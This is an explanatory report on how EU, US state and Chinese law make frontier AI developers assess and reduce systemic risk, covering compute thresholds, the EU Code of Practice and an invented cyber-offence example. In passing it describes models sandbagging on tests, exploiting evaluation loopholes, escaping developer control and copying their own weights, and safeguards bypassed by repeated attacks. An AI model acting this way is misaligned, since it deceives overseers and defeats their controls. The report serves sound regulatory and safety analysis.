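# How the EU, the United States and China make AI developers monitor and reduce systemic risks

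## The laws and the authorities that apply them

Laws on systemic AI risk require developers of the most capable AI models to look for and reduce large-scale dangers in those models, report serious incidents and answer to a public authority. They cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write software, explain chemistry or operate a computer with little supervision. The European Union regulates these models in part of the AI Act, its single statute for the whole field of AI. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law, but Congress has not passed a comprehensive one. China relies on its Cybersecurity Law, 2023 rules for generative AI services, and technical standards rather than a single AI law.

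The laws respond to the fact that developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer trains and tests a model in private, so it learns what the model can do, and where the safeguards fail, before anyone outside does. A regulator that sees only what developers choose to publish can't easily tell a careful firm from a careless one. California's legislators gave roughly this reason for acting in the findings that open their 2025 law, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They noted that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. New York's legislators adopted nearly the same finding in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

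The people at risk are also often not the developer's customers. Someone who dies in an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help may never have used the model, and so had no chance to choose a safer one. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker made a similar argument when he signed his state's law, saying that without rules a few firms could "evade accountability and push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people", the Daily Herald reported.

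### Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

The AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65), and the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model into the products that other firms build on it.

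This definition contains no number, and its reference point moves as the best models improve. On a literal reading, a danger that only the best models pose today could fall outside the definition once every cheap model poses it too, because it would no longer be specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) makes the definition more concrete with examples: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material.

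California's term is catastrophic risk, and it does depend on numbers. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model (a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations) will materially contribute to a disaster of a certain size. The size is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident. In that incident the model must also do one of the following:

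- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

California's law treats a risk as catastrophic only if the possible harm is large enough and would come from one of the listed types of conduct. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, wrongly presents the casualty and damage figures as one of four alternatives, which would make the law far broader than it is. Under the statute, a model that escapes its developer's control but could do only minor damage poses no catastrophic risk. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form from a source other than a foundation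 model, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage. New York's law has the same definition, and Illinois's law tracks it closely, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The European and American definitions overlap on bioweapons and on AI that escapes control, but they differ elsewhere. A popular chatbot that could feed millions of European voters false claims before an election is plausibly a systemic risk under the EU definition, because it combines harmful manipulation with enormous reach. It is not a catastrophic risk under California's definition, because persuasion is not on the list of conduct and distorting an election does not involve 50 casualties or lost property.

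If a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model that could foreseeably steal more than $1 billion from an American bank without human direction, California's definition covers the risk, because development alone is enough. The EU's definition probably doesn't cover it. Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act excludes models in pre-release research and development from the category of general-purpose AI model, and Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. However, once a model with systemic risk is on the EU market, Article 55 requires its provider to assess risks that stem from the model's development as well as from its use.

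Neither China's Cybersecurity Law nor its 2023 measures contain a counterpart to these definitions. Chinese texts usually use the word *anquan*, which means both safety and security and covers issues ranging from data leaks to political content. The 2023 measures place extra requirements on services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, regardless of how many casualties those services could cause. The closest match to the Western terms is in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary document. Its second version, from September 2025, discusses loss of human control over AI and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

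### The main instruments and their dates

| Jurisdiction | Instrument | Dates | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Act | General-purpose model duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Binding |
| EU | General-purpose AI Code of Practice | July 2025 | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
| EU | AI Omnibus | Publication on 24 July 2026; in force three days later | Binding; amends the AI Act |
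| California | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Binding |
| New York | RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Binding |
| Illinois | SB 315 | In force from 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | Binding |
| US (federal) | AI Risk Management Framework | 2023 | Voluntary |
| China | Cybersecurity Law | In force since 2017; amendments since 1 January 2026 | Binding |
| China | Interim measures for generative AI services | In force since 15 August 2023 | Binding |
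| China | Technical standards for generative AI | Various; basic security requirements since 1 November 2025 | Some mandatory, some recommended |

In the EU, the duties began on 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce them until the Commission gained powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), a model that was on the market before August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to comply. In December 2026, a provider can therefore owe the Commission full documentation for its newest model and still have months to prepare the same documents for an older one.

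In 2026 the EU adopted the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. A system is high-risk because of what people use it for, such as recruitment or a safety function in a machine, while systemic risk depends on what the underlying model can do.

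The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to compliance being more burdensome than expected, because the technical standards for high-risk systems and the national bodies that would check them were late. Those reasons don't apply well to general-purpose models, whose providers already had a Code of Practice to work from and a single supervisor in Brussels.

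The US rules are newer and have changed quickly. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*). In January 2025, the Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety and turned federal policy towards removing barriers to AI development. California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047.

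New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but she objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, and she agreed changes with the legislature. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 aligned the act with California's law. Accounts written before then, including the Future of Privacy Forum's, describe different thresholds and much higher fines.

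Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law is the first of the three to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) notes that this requirement takes effect a year after most of the law's other duties.

Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes the three state laws as together creating a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting. That seems right about the general template, but the deadlines still differ, and the federal government is trying to displace state AI laws altogether.

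China's most recent statutory change is the first amendment of the Cybersecurity Law since it took effect in 2017. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), a new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research, algorithms, training data and computing power, and other amendments raise the fines for breaches of cybersecurity duties. Article 20 also calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety oversight of AI, but as a statement of policy it gives developers no specific tasks. Those are in the 2023 measures, which apply to generative AI services for the public in mainland China, and in the standards that explain how to meet them.

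### Statutes, codes, standards and frameworks

These instruments differ mainly in what happens to a company that ignores them. A statute creates a duty, and an authority can penalise a breach. Prabhakar and colleagues point out that a statute can leave the details of how it works to later rules, while voluntary guidance can explain a practice more fully yet carry no penalty.

Providers can choose whether to follow the EU's code of practice. Those that don't are still bound by the duties in Article 55 and must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means. Providers may rely on the Code only until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Such a standard is also voluntary, but it carries more legal weight than the Code. A provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which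 means the Commission starts by assuming that the provider complies with the duties the standard covers.

China issues both mandatory standards, which companies must follow and which have the prefix "GB", and recommended standards, which have the prefix "GB/T". Its 2025 standard for labelling AI-generated content is mandatory, while its basic security requirements for generative AI services are formally only recommended. However, a company has little to gain from ignoring a recommended standard if a regulator uses it to decide whether a service may launch.

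Voluntary frameworks have the least force. The AI Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is advice on how organisations should find and manage AI risks, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. Developers' own safety frameworks used to be voluntary too, but California now requires the largest firms to publish one and can seek a penalty if a firm doesn't follow its own framework. Developers still write most of the content, and vague commitments may be easier to keep than precise ones.

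### The authorities

The EU has put general-purpose models under one central supervisor, while in the United States the work falls to a scattering of state offices. The main authorities are:

- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models across the EU. It is not a separate agency: under Article 3(47) of the AI Act, any reference to the Office means the Commission.
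- The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises the AI Office and national authorities on enforcement.
- State attorneys general bring the court cases. In California only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, while the state's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports.
- DIGIT, New York's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, registers large developers and receives incident reports. It belongs to the state's Department of Financial Services.
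- CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models. It enforces none of the state laws.
- The CAC, the Cyberspace Administration of China, is the main regulator of online services and generative AI. It runs the filing system, through which public AI services submit a security assessment and register before launch.

New York's Department of Financial Services is the American body closest to a conventional regulator. It can write rules to implement the RAISE Act as needed, a broad power that California's legislature did not give its own agency, and large developers have to pay the running costs of its new office, DIGIT. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that the department, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, may try to take a similar lead on AI. The department has had little time to prepare. DIGIT opened its registration portal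 on 10 November 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the Act in court, and she was still hiring for it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

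## Which models and developers are covered

The EU, California and New York decide which models to supervise mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). China decides by whether the public can use the service. A developer can therefore have heavy duties for a model in one jurisdiction and none for the same model in another.

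### The EU's presumption

A model must first be general-purpose to fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria can still fall outside the definition if it can perform only one task. One of the Commission's examples is a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech.

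Under Article 51, a general-purpose model that exceeds a second, higher threshold of 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The count is cumulative and, according to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including pre-training (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of data), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

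The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and end users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. A fairly small model with a very large number of users could qualify this way.

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that its model will meet it. Providers usually learn this before the model meets the threshold, because they plan such expensive training runs in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimate that developers know one to three weeks before the final pre-training run begins that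 the model will meet the threshold. The notification would then be due around the start of training, months before there is a finished model to examine.

A provider can argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. This is hard to show before the model exists, though Erben and colleagues suggest that comparisons with existing models could help. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even if the provider contests the presumption, and they end only if the Commission tells the provider that it has accepted the argument.

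If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model anyway. Providers of designated models can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

### The American thresholds

California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes operations used for the original training and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even before releasing it.

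Both states then divide developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, defined as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue including its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework and meet several other duties. Before the March 2026 amendment, New York's act instead covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on compute, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

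Revenue is a reasonable basis for deciding how much paperwork to demand of a company, because it shows what the company can afford, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous the company's models are. A well-funded start-up with few sales could train a model as capable as any on the market and face only the lighter duties. However, the rule on affiliates stops a large group from getting the same treatment by training its models in a small subsidiary.

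New York's law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It exempts qualifying academic research by accredited New York colleges and universities, according to a guide in the National Law Review.

California has no counterpart to the EU's designation power. The attorney general can't bring a model below the threshold of 10^26 operations under SB 53, however capable it is. The state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

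### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer trains a model with 300 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, running the model forwards takes about two operations per parameter, and working backwards through it to correct the parameters takes about four more. That gives a simple approximation:

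Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP

Only active parameters count because some models use only some of their parameters for each token. The result would be the same for a model with a trillion parameters that used 300 billion of them per token.

The total is 2.7 times the EU threshold, so the EU presumes that the model has systemic risk, and its provider has to notify the Commission. The total is only about a quarter of the American threshold of 10^26, so the model is not a frontier model in California, and SB 53 places no duties on the developer for it, however high the developer's revenue. To reach the American threshold, the developer would have to train the same model on about 56 trillion tokens.

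What China's 2023 measures require depends on whether anyone offers a service built on the model to the public in mainland China, and whether that service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, rather than on this calculation. A general chatbot would almost certainly meet both conditions, and the company offering it would need a security assessment and a filing. The measures would not apply if the developer used the model only for its own research or sold access only abroad. A small model behind a popular app in mainland China is therefore covered even though a far more capable model used only for research is not.

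Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a real model of about this size. Erben and colleagues estimate its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed count, a difference of about 6%. Meta released it in 2024, so the EU's later deadline for older models, August 2027, applies.

### Compute as a proxy for capability

The Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, objects to using a single number at all. It sees the thresholds as a break with the Act's original design, which was technologically neutral and based on the context in which people use AI.

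One technical objection concerns distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with little compute. The Commission has partly addressed this by counting smaller variants as general-purpose models if the larger model behind them met the test, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). This rule is easy to apply when one company makes both models. But a rival that distils a closed model through paid access may not know how much compute the original took, and its own hardware records won't include that figure.

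What counts toward the total is also unsettled, so two honest developers could report different figures for the same work. Recital 111 includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but Erben and colleagues would leave out compute spent on data that other developers could reuse, because that data's value doesn't depend on the model being trained.

Another weakness of the training compute figure is that it leaves out compute used at run time. Models such as OpenAI's o1 reason at length before they answer, and they do better when they have more compute for that reasoning.

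Additional training that uses relatively little compute can also make a model much more capable. Erben and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which extra training with about 2% of the original compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The Chinese company DeepSeek used only about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the later training that improved its reasoning. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

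A regulator also has to be able to check the number. Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report it in two ways, once with the formula above and once from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they reached. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, that cluster would need about 48 days to train the 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP model. If a provider ran such a cluster for 48 days but declared only 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have good reason to question the figure.

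The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models that had both. A difference of that size would not change the result for the example model, but it could for a model close to the threshold.

Undeclared training runs are much harder to find. The study suggests keeping a database of large computing clusters, investigating models that perform too well for their declared compute, and protecting whistleblowers. Cloud companies could supply better evidence, but according to the study, it is unclear whether the Act authorizes the Commission to obtain their data.

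Defenders of the threshold reply that it only has to be a first filter that is easy to apply. A developer knows its compute budget before training starts, while benchmark scores need a finished model. Companies with large compute budgets can also afford to comply. Mistakes matter less if someone can correct them later, and in the EU a provider can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The reply is less convincing in California, where a distilled model that took 10^25 operations to train stays outside SB 53 however capable it is, unless the legislature changes the definition.

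### Whether to raise the EU threshold

A compute threshold is a rough filter, but it still has to be set at a sensible level. Training compute for notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models grows tenfold relative to any fixed threshold in about a year and a half. The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would pass 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

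The Act's wording favours raising the threshold, because it defines systemic risk relative to the most advanced models. But training methods keep improving, so 10^25 FLOP produces a more capable model each year, and a regulator that wanted to cover every model above a fixed level of ability would have to lower the threshold.

Raising the threshold also has political support. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, and Article 51 requires it to do so when the state of the art makes it necessary.

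In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises press coverage of an internal note. The criteria for systemic risk had lower priority in the note, which is unfortunate if designation is meant to correct the threshold's mistakes. By April the Commission still had not committed to an update, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). As of 27 July 2026, after the AI Omnibus, the threshold was still 10^25 (European Commission, *Article 51*). Raising it to 10^26 would free the example model from the presumption and match California's threshold.

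Researchers have proposed other measures to use alongside compute. One study for the Joint Research Centre suggests counting a model's users, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Another, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, suggests combining scores from several benchmarks and comparing the result with that of a reference model chosen by the regulator. Both measures are more closely related than compute to the risks the Act addresses, but neither can be used to identify a model before training.

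### Firms that modify a model and open-weight models

Many companies build on a model that someone else trained. In the EU, such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about five trillion tokens of further training. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use less than 0.01% of the original compute.

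If a company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. The test applies only to outside firms. When the original provider updates its own model, the result still counts as the same model, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

A company that passes the test normally has to document only its own changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. Few companies are likely to pass the test. Further training on the scale of DeepSeek's work on R1 would fall below the one-third threshold, so an outside firm could greatly improve a model's reasoning without becoming its provider.

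California and New York set no such fraction. Their totals include the compute a developer uses to modify an existing model, but it isn't clear whether a small company that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model must also count the compute used in the original training.

These rules matter most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The EU exempts providers from some duties if they release a model free of charge under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and information on its use. They don't have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or supply it to firms that build on the model, and those based outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

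The EU's exemptions for open-source models don't apply to models with systemic risk. The provider of an open-weight model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has the same duties as the provider of a closed one, unless it rebuts the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. An open-weight provider can't recall or patch copies that other people have downloaded, so it has to do most of its work on reducing risk before release.

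SB 53 also makes no exception for open weights, but it omits the requirement in California's vetoed SB 1047 that developers be able to shut their models down completely. Critics had called that requirement a barrier to open-source development. Under China's 2023 measures, a company that offers an open-weight model to the public as a chatbot is responsible for that service, even if another firm trained the model.

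## The EU's required risk-management process

Article 55 of the EU AI Act gives the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk four duties, on top of those that come with any general-purpose model. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources
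- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible corrective measures
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

The article doesn't specify which risks to look for, how good a test has to be or how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice covers the first two in detail and mostly leaves the third to the provider. Nine independent experts appointed by the Commission led the drafting. The chapter's ten commitments roughly follow the order in which a provider would do the work (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

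### Writing a framework and analysing the risks

A provider that signs the Code first writes a Safety and Security Framework, a standing plan that covers all its models. In it, the provider explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards it will add as its models become more capable, and who in the firm is responsible. The provider must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has now, and disclose whether outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to go ahead with a model.

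The framework must be ready within four weeks of the provider notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Because providers usually have to notify around the start of training, a firm's first framework should exist months before the model is finished. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year after release, the provider reviews the framework and records any time it didn't follow its own plan, and why.

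The provider also carries out a full risk assessment of each model before release, beginning with a list of risks. Every signatory must assess these four:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more damaging.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
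- **Loss of control:** people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must also search for other risks of the kinds named in the Act's definition of systemic risk. The Code's examples include damage to public mental health and the concentration of power. Providers have more freedom here, because they decide which of the risks they list count as systemic.

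For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm could come about and then gathers evidence. Some of this evidence isn't specific to the model, such as records of past incidents or interviews with experts, and the rest comes from testing the model. The provider uses both kinds to build a risk model, which traces the steps from the AI model to the harm, and to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The Code accepts an estimate in the form of a number, a rating such as "moderate", or a pairing such as an unlikely event with a high impact.

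The testing rules are among the most detailed in the chapter, because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe. Testers must bring out at least as much of the model's ability as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms when it detects a test. They need enough time, which the Code puts at 20 business days or more for most risks, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider searches early and can't find any who are qualified, or the model is no more dangerous than one that has already gone through the process.

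Even good tests have become less reliable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A provider could therefore follow every rule on testing and still miss a dangerous capability.

### Deciding, mitigating and reporting

The provider decides whether a risk is acceptable by sorting its models into tiers, which are levels of danger defined mainly by what a model can do. It must set measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, with at least one tier above the model's current level, so that the next limit is in place before any model reaches it. The provider then adds a safety margin to allow for test errors, improvements in the model after the assessment, and safeguards that fail.

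The provider may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it finds each systemic risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations and repeat the assessment.

Safety mitigations reduce the harm a model can do. A provider can filter the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its inputs and outputs, or give users access in stages. These mitigations have to withstand attempts to get around them.

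Security mitigations protect the model from theft. The provider names the attackers it intends to keep out, which must include insiders and private hacking groups. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. Insiders include AI models, since a model might copy its own weights (its trained parameters) out of the company's storage. The Code's minimum list does not name government hackers, so a provider has to plan for them only if it should expect them to attack. Providers of the best models probably should expect this, because those models are so valuable. The security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download.

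The provider sets out its case in a model report for the AI Office. The report must contain:

- a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each
- a description of the mitigations and their limitations
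- any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers
- an outline of how the provider plans to develop the model over the next six months

Requiring random samples is useful because the provider can't pick only the flattering ones, and the AI Office can ask for more. However, the AI Office doesn't approve the report. The provider has to submit it by the day the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can send a shorter interim report first and the full version up to 15 business days after that day. The public may therefore be using a model before any official has read the full justification for releasing it.

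The Code's eighth commitment divides responsibility within the firm into four roles. A board committee or similar body oversees the process. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process. An internal auditor or equivalent assures the board that the whole arrangement is adequate. To be sure of meeting the commitment, a firm must not let the monitoring executive also run research or products. Small and medium-sized firms can use a simpler structure.

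These roles have evidently caused some confusion. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), an October report, focuses on them because they most need clarification, and provides a detailed checklist. It also covers the requirement to give the people in these roles enough staff, money, information and computing power.

The last two commitments deal with incident reports, which are due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and with record-keeping and publication.

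### Cyber offence in an imagined model

Take the imagined model from the previous section, which the EU presumes to have systemic risk. Suppose its provider has signed the Code and wants to sell access to the model as a programming assistant. The tiers and scores below are invented, since the Code leaves them to the provider. Its framework might define these tiers for cyber offence:

| Tier | What the model can do | How the provider measures it | What release requires |
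|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help an unskilled person carry out known attacks | Solves 50 of 100 standard hacking exercises | Training to refuse harmful requests; basic monitoring |
| 2 | Break into an ordinary company's network without human help | Takes over 10 of 20 simulated company networks | Filters that block attacks; full cyber abilities for vetted customers only; stronger protection against theft |
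| 3 | Do the same to a well-defended power company | Takes over 2 of 20 simulated power company networks | Safeguards that the provider does not yet have, so no release |

The provider begins with a scenario in which a criminal gang attacks dozens of hospitals at once and demands a ransom from each. It studies past attacks and breaks them into steps: finding a weakness, getting in, spreading through the network and locking the files. Suppose it concludes that such gangs are limited mainly by a shortage of people skilled enough to get in and spread through the network. A model that could do both without human help would remove that limit, so the provider concentrates its tests on those two steps.

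In the first round of tests, the model takes over 4 of the 20 company networks. The testers suspect this understates its ability, because it refused some tasks and ran out of time on others. They retrain it to stop refusing, give it standard hacking tools and let it run for longer, as a determined gang might. It then takes over 7 of the 20 company networks and none of the power company networks.

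The model's score of 7 is below the Tier 2 threshold of 10. But the provider's framework includes a safety margin that lowers the threshold to 6, so the model counts as Tier 2. The provider added the margin because its past tests have underestimated its models and customers often build better tools around a model after release. Without the margin, the provider could have sold the model with only the light safeguards of Tier 1.

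The provider adds the Tier 2 safeguards and asks outside testers to attack them. Repeated attempts matter a great deal here. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, found that sophisticated attackers could bypass models' safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and the attempts are independent, then:

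1 − (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.067

A safeguard that stops 93% of single attempts would fail about half the time against someone who tries ten times. The provider's framework sensibly sets its limit for repeated attempts, so attackers with ten tries each may succeed in no more than 5 of 100 cases.

The outside testers succeed in 30 of 100. That risk is unacceptable under the provider's own criteria, so the provider can't release the model yet. It starts suspending accounts that repeatedly trigger the filters and removes the most dangerous functions from the ordinary version. After another full round of assessment, the figure is 4 in 100, and the provider decides to release the model. Ordinary customers get the restricted version, while vetted security firms get the fuller one because they need to find weaknesses to fix them.

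Publishing the weights would be much harder to justify, because the provider can't suspend the account of someone who runs a downloaded copy, and that person can retrain the model. Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse "unlearning", a technique for removing dangerous knowledge from a model.

Anthropic used staged access for its Claude Mythos model. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners to reduce the risk of misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and to give defenders time to adapt.

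The provider's work continues after release. Suppose that four months later it wants to let the model work unattended for days on customers' servers. That would materially change what the model can do, so the provider must complete a new full assessment and update its model report before launching the feature. It must also reassess if it has good reason to think that events have undermined its original justification. Possible reasons include:

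- a serious incident or a near miss that involves this model or a similar one
- a new testing method that shows the old tests were materially inaccurate
- a material change in how customers use the model
- one of the conditions that the provider itself listed in its model report

If none of this happens, the provider must still send the AI Office an updated report every six months for as long as the model is among the provider's most capable on the market. There are exceptions, for example if the model's abilities haven't changed or the provider will release a more capable model within a month. Between full assessments, the provider runs lighter automated tests at points set in advance, such as after a certain amount of further training.

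### The legal effect of signing

The Code is voluntary, and the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories will have a lower administrative burden and more legal certainty than developers who show compliance in other ways.

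A provider that does not sign the Code of Practice, as Meta has chosen not to, must design its own process and persuade the Commission that it meets the requirements of Article 55. Under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories can also expect more requests for information and will have to provide more detail (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

A firm that signs the Code can face the same investigation and fines as any other, for example if it files a weak model report. The Code's statement of objectives says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Even a firm that follows every measure could in principle breach Article 55, although the Commission would find it awkward to fine a firm for following a process it had endorsed.

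Following a harmonised standard would put providers in a stronger position than following the Code, because it carries a presumption of conformity. If the provider in the cyber example had followed a standard on testing, the Commission would need grounds to reject its tests. Because the provider followed only the Code, it has to argue that its tests were adequate. A standard on testing would not help it defend its cybersecurity, though.

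### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

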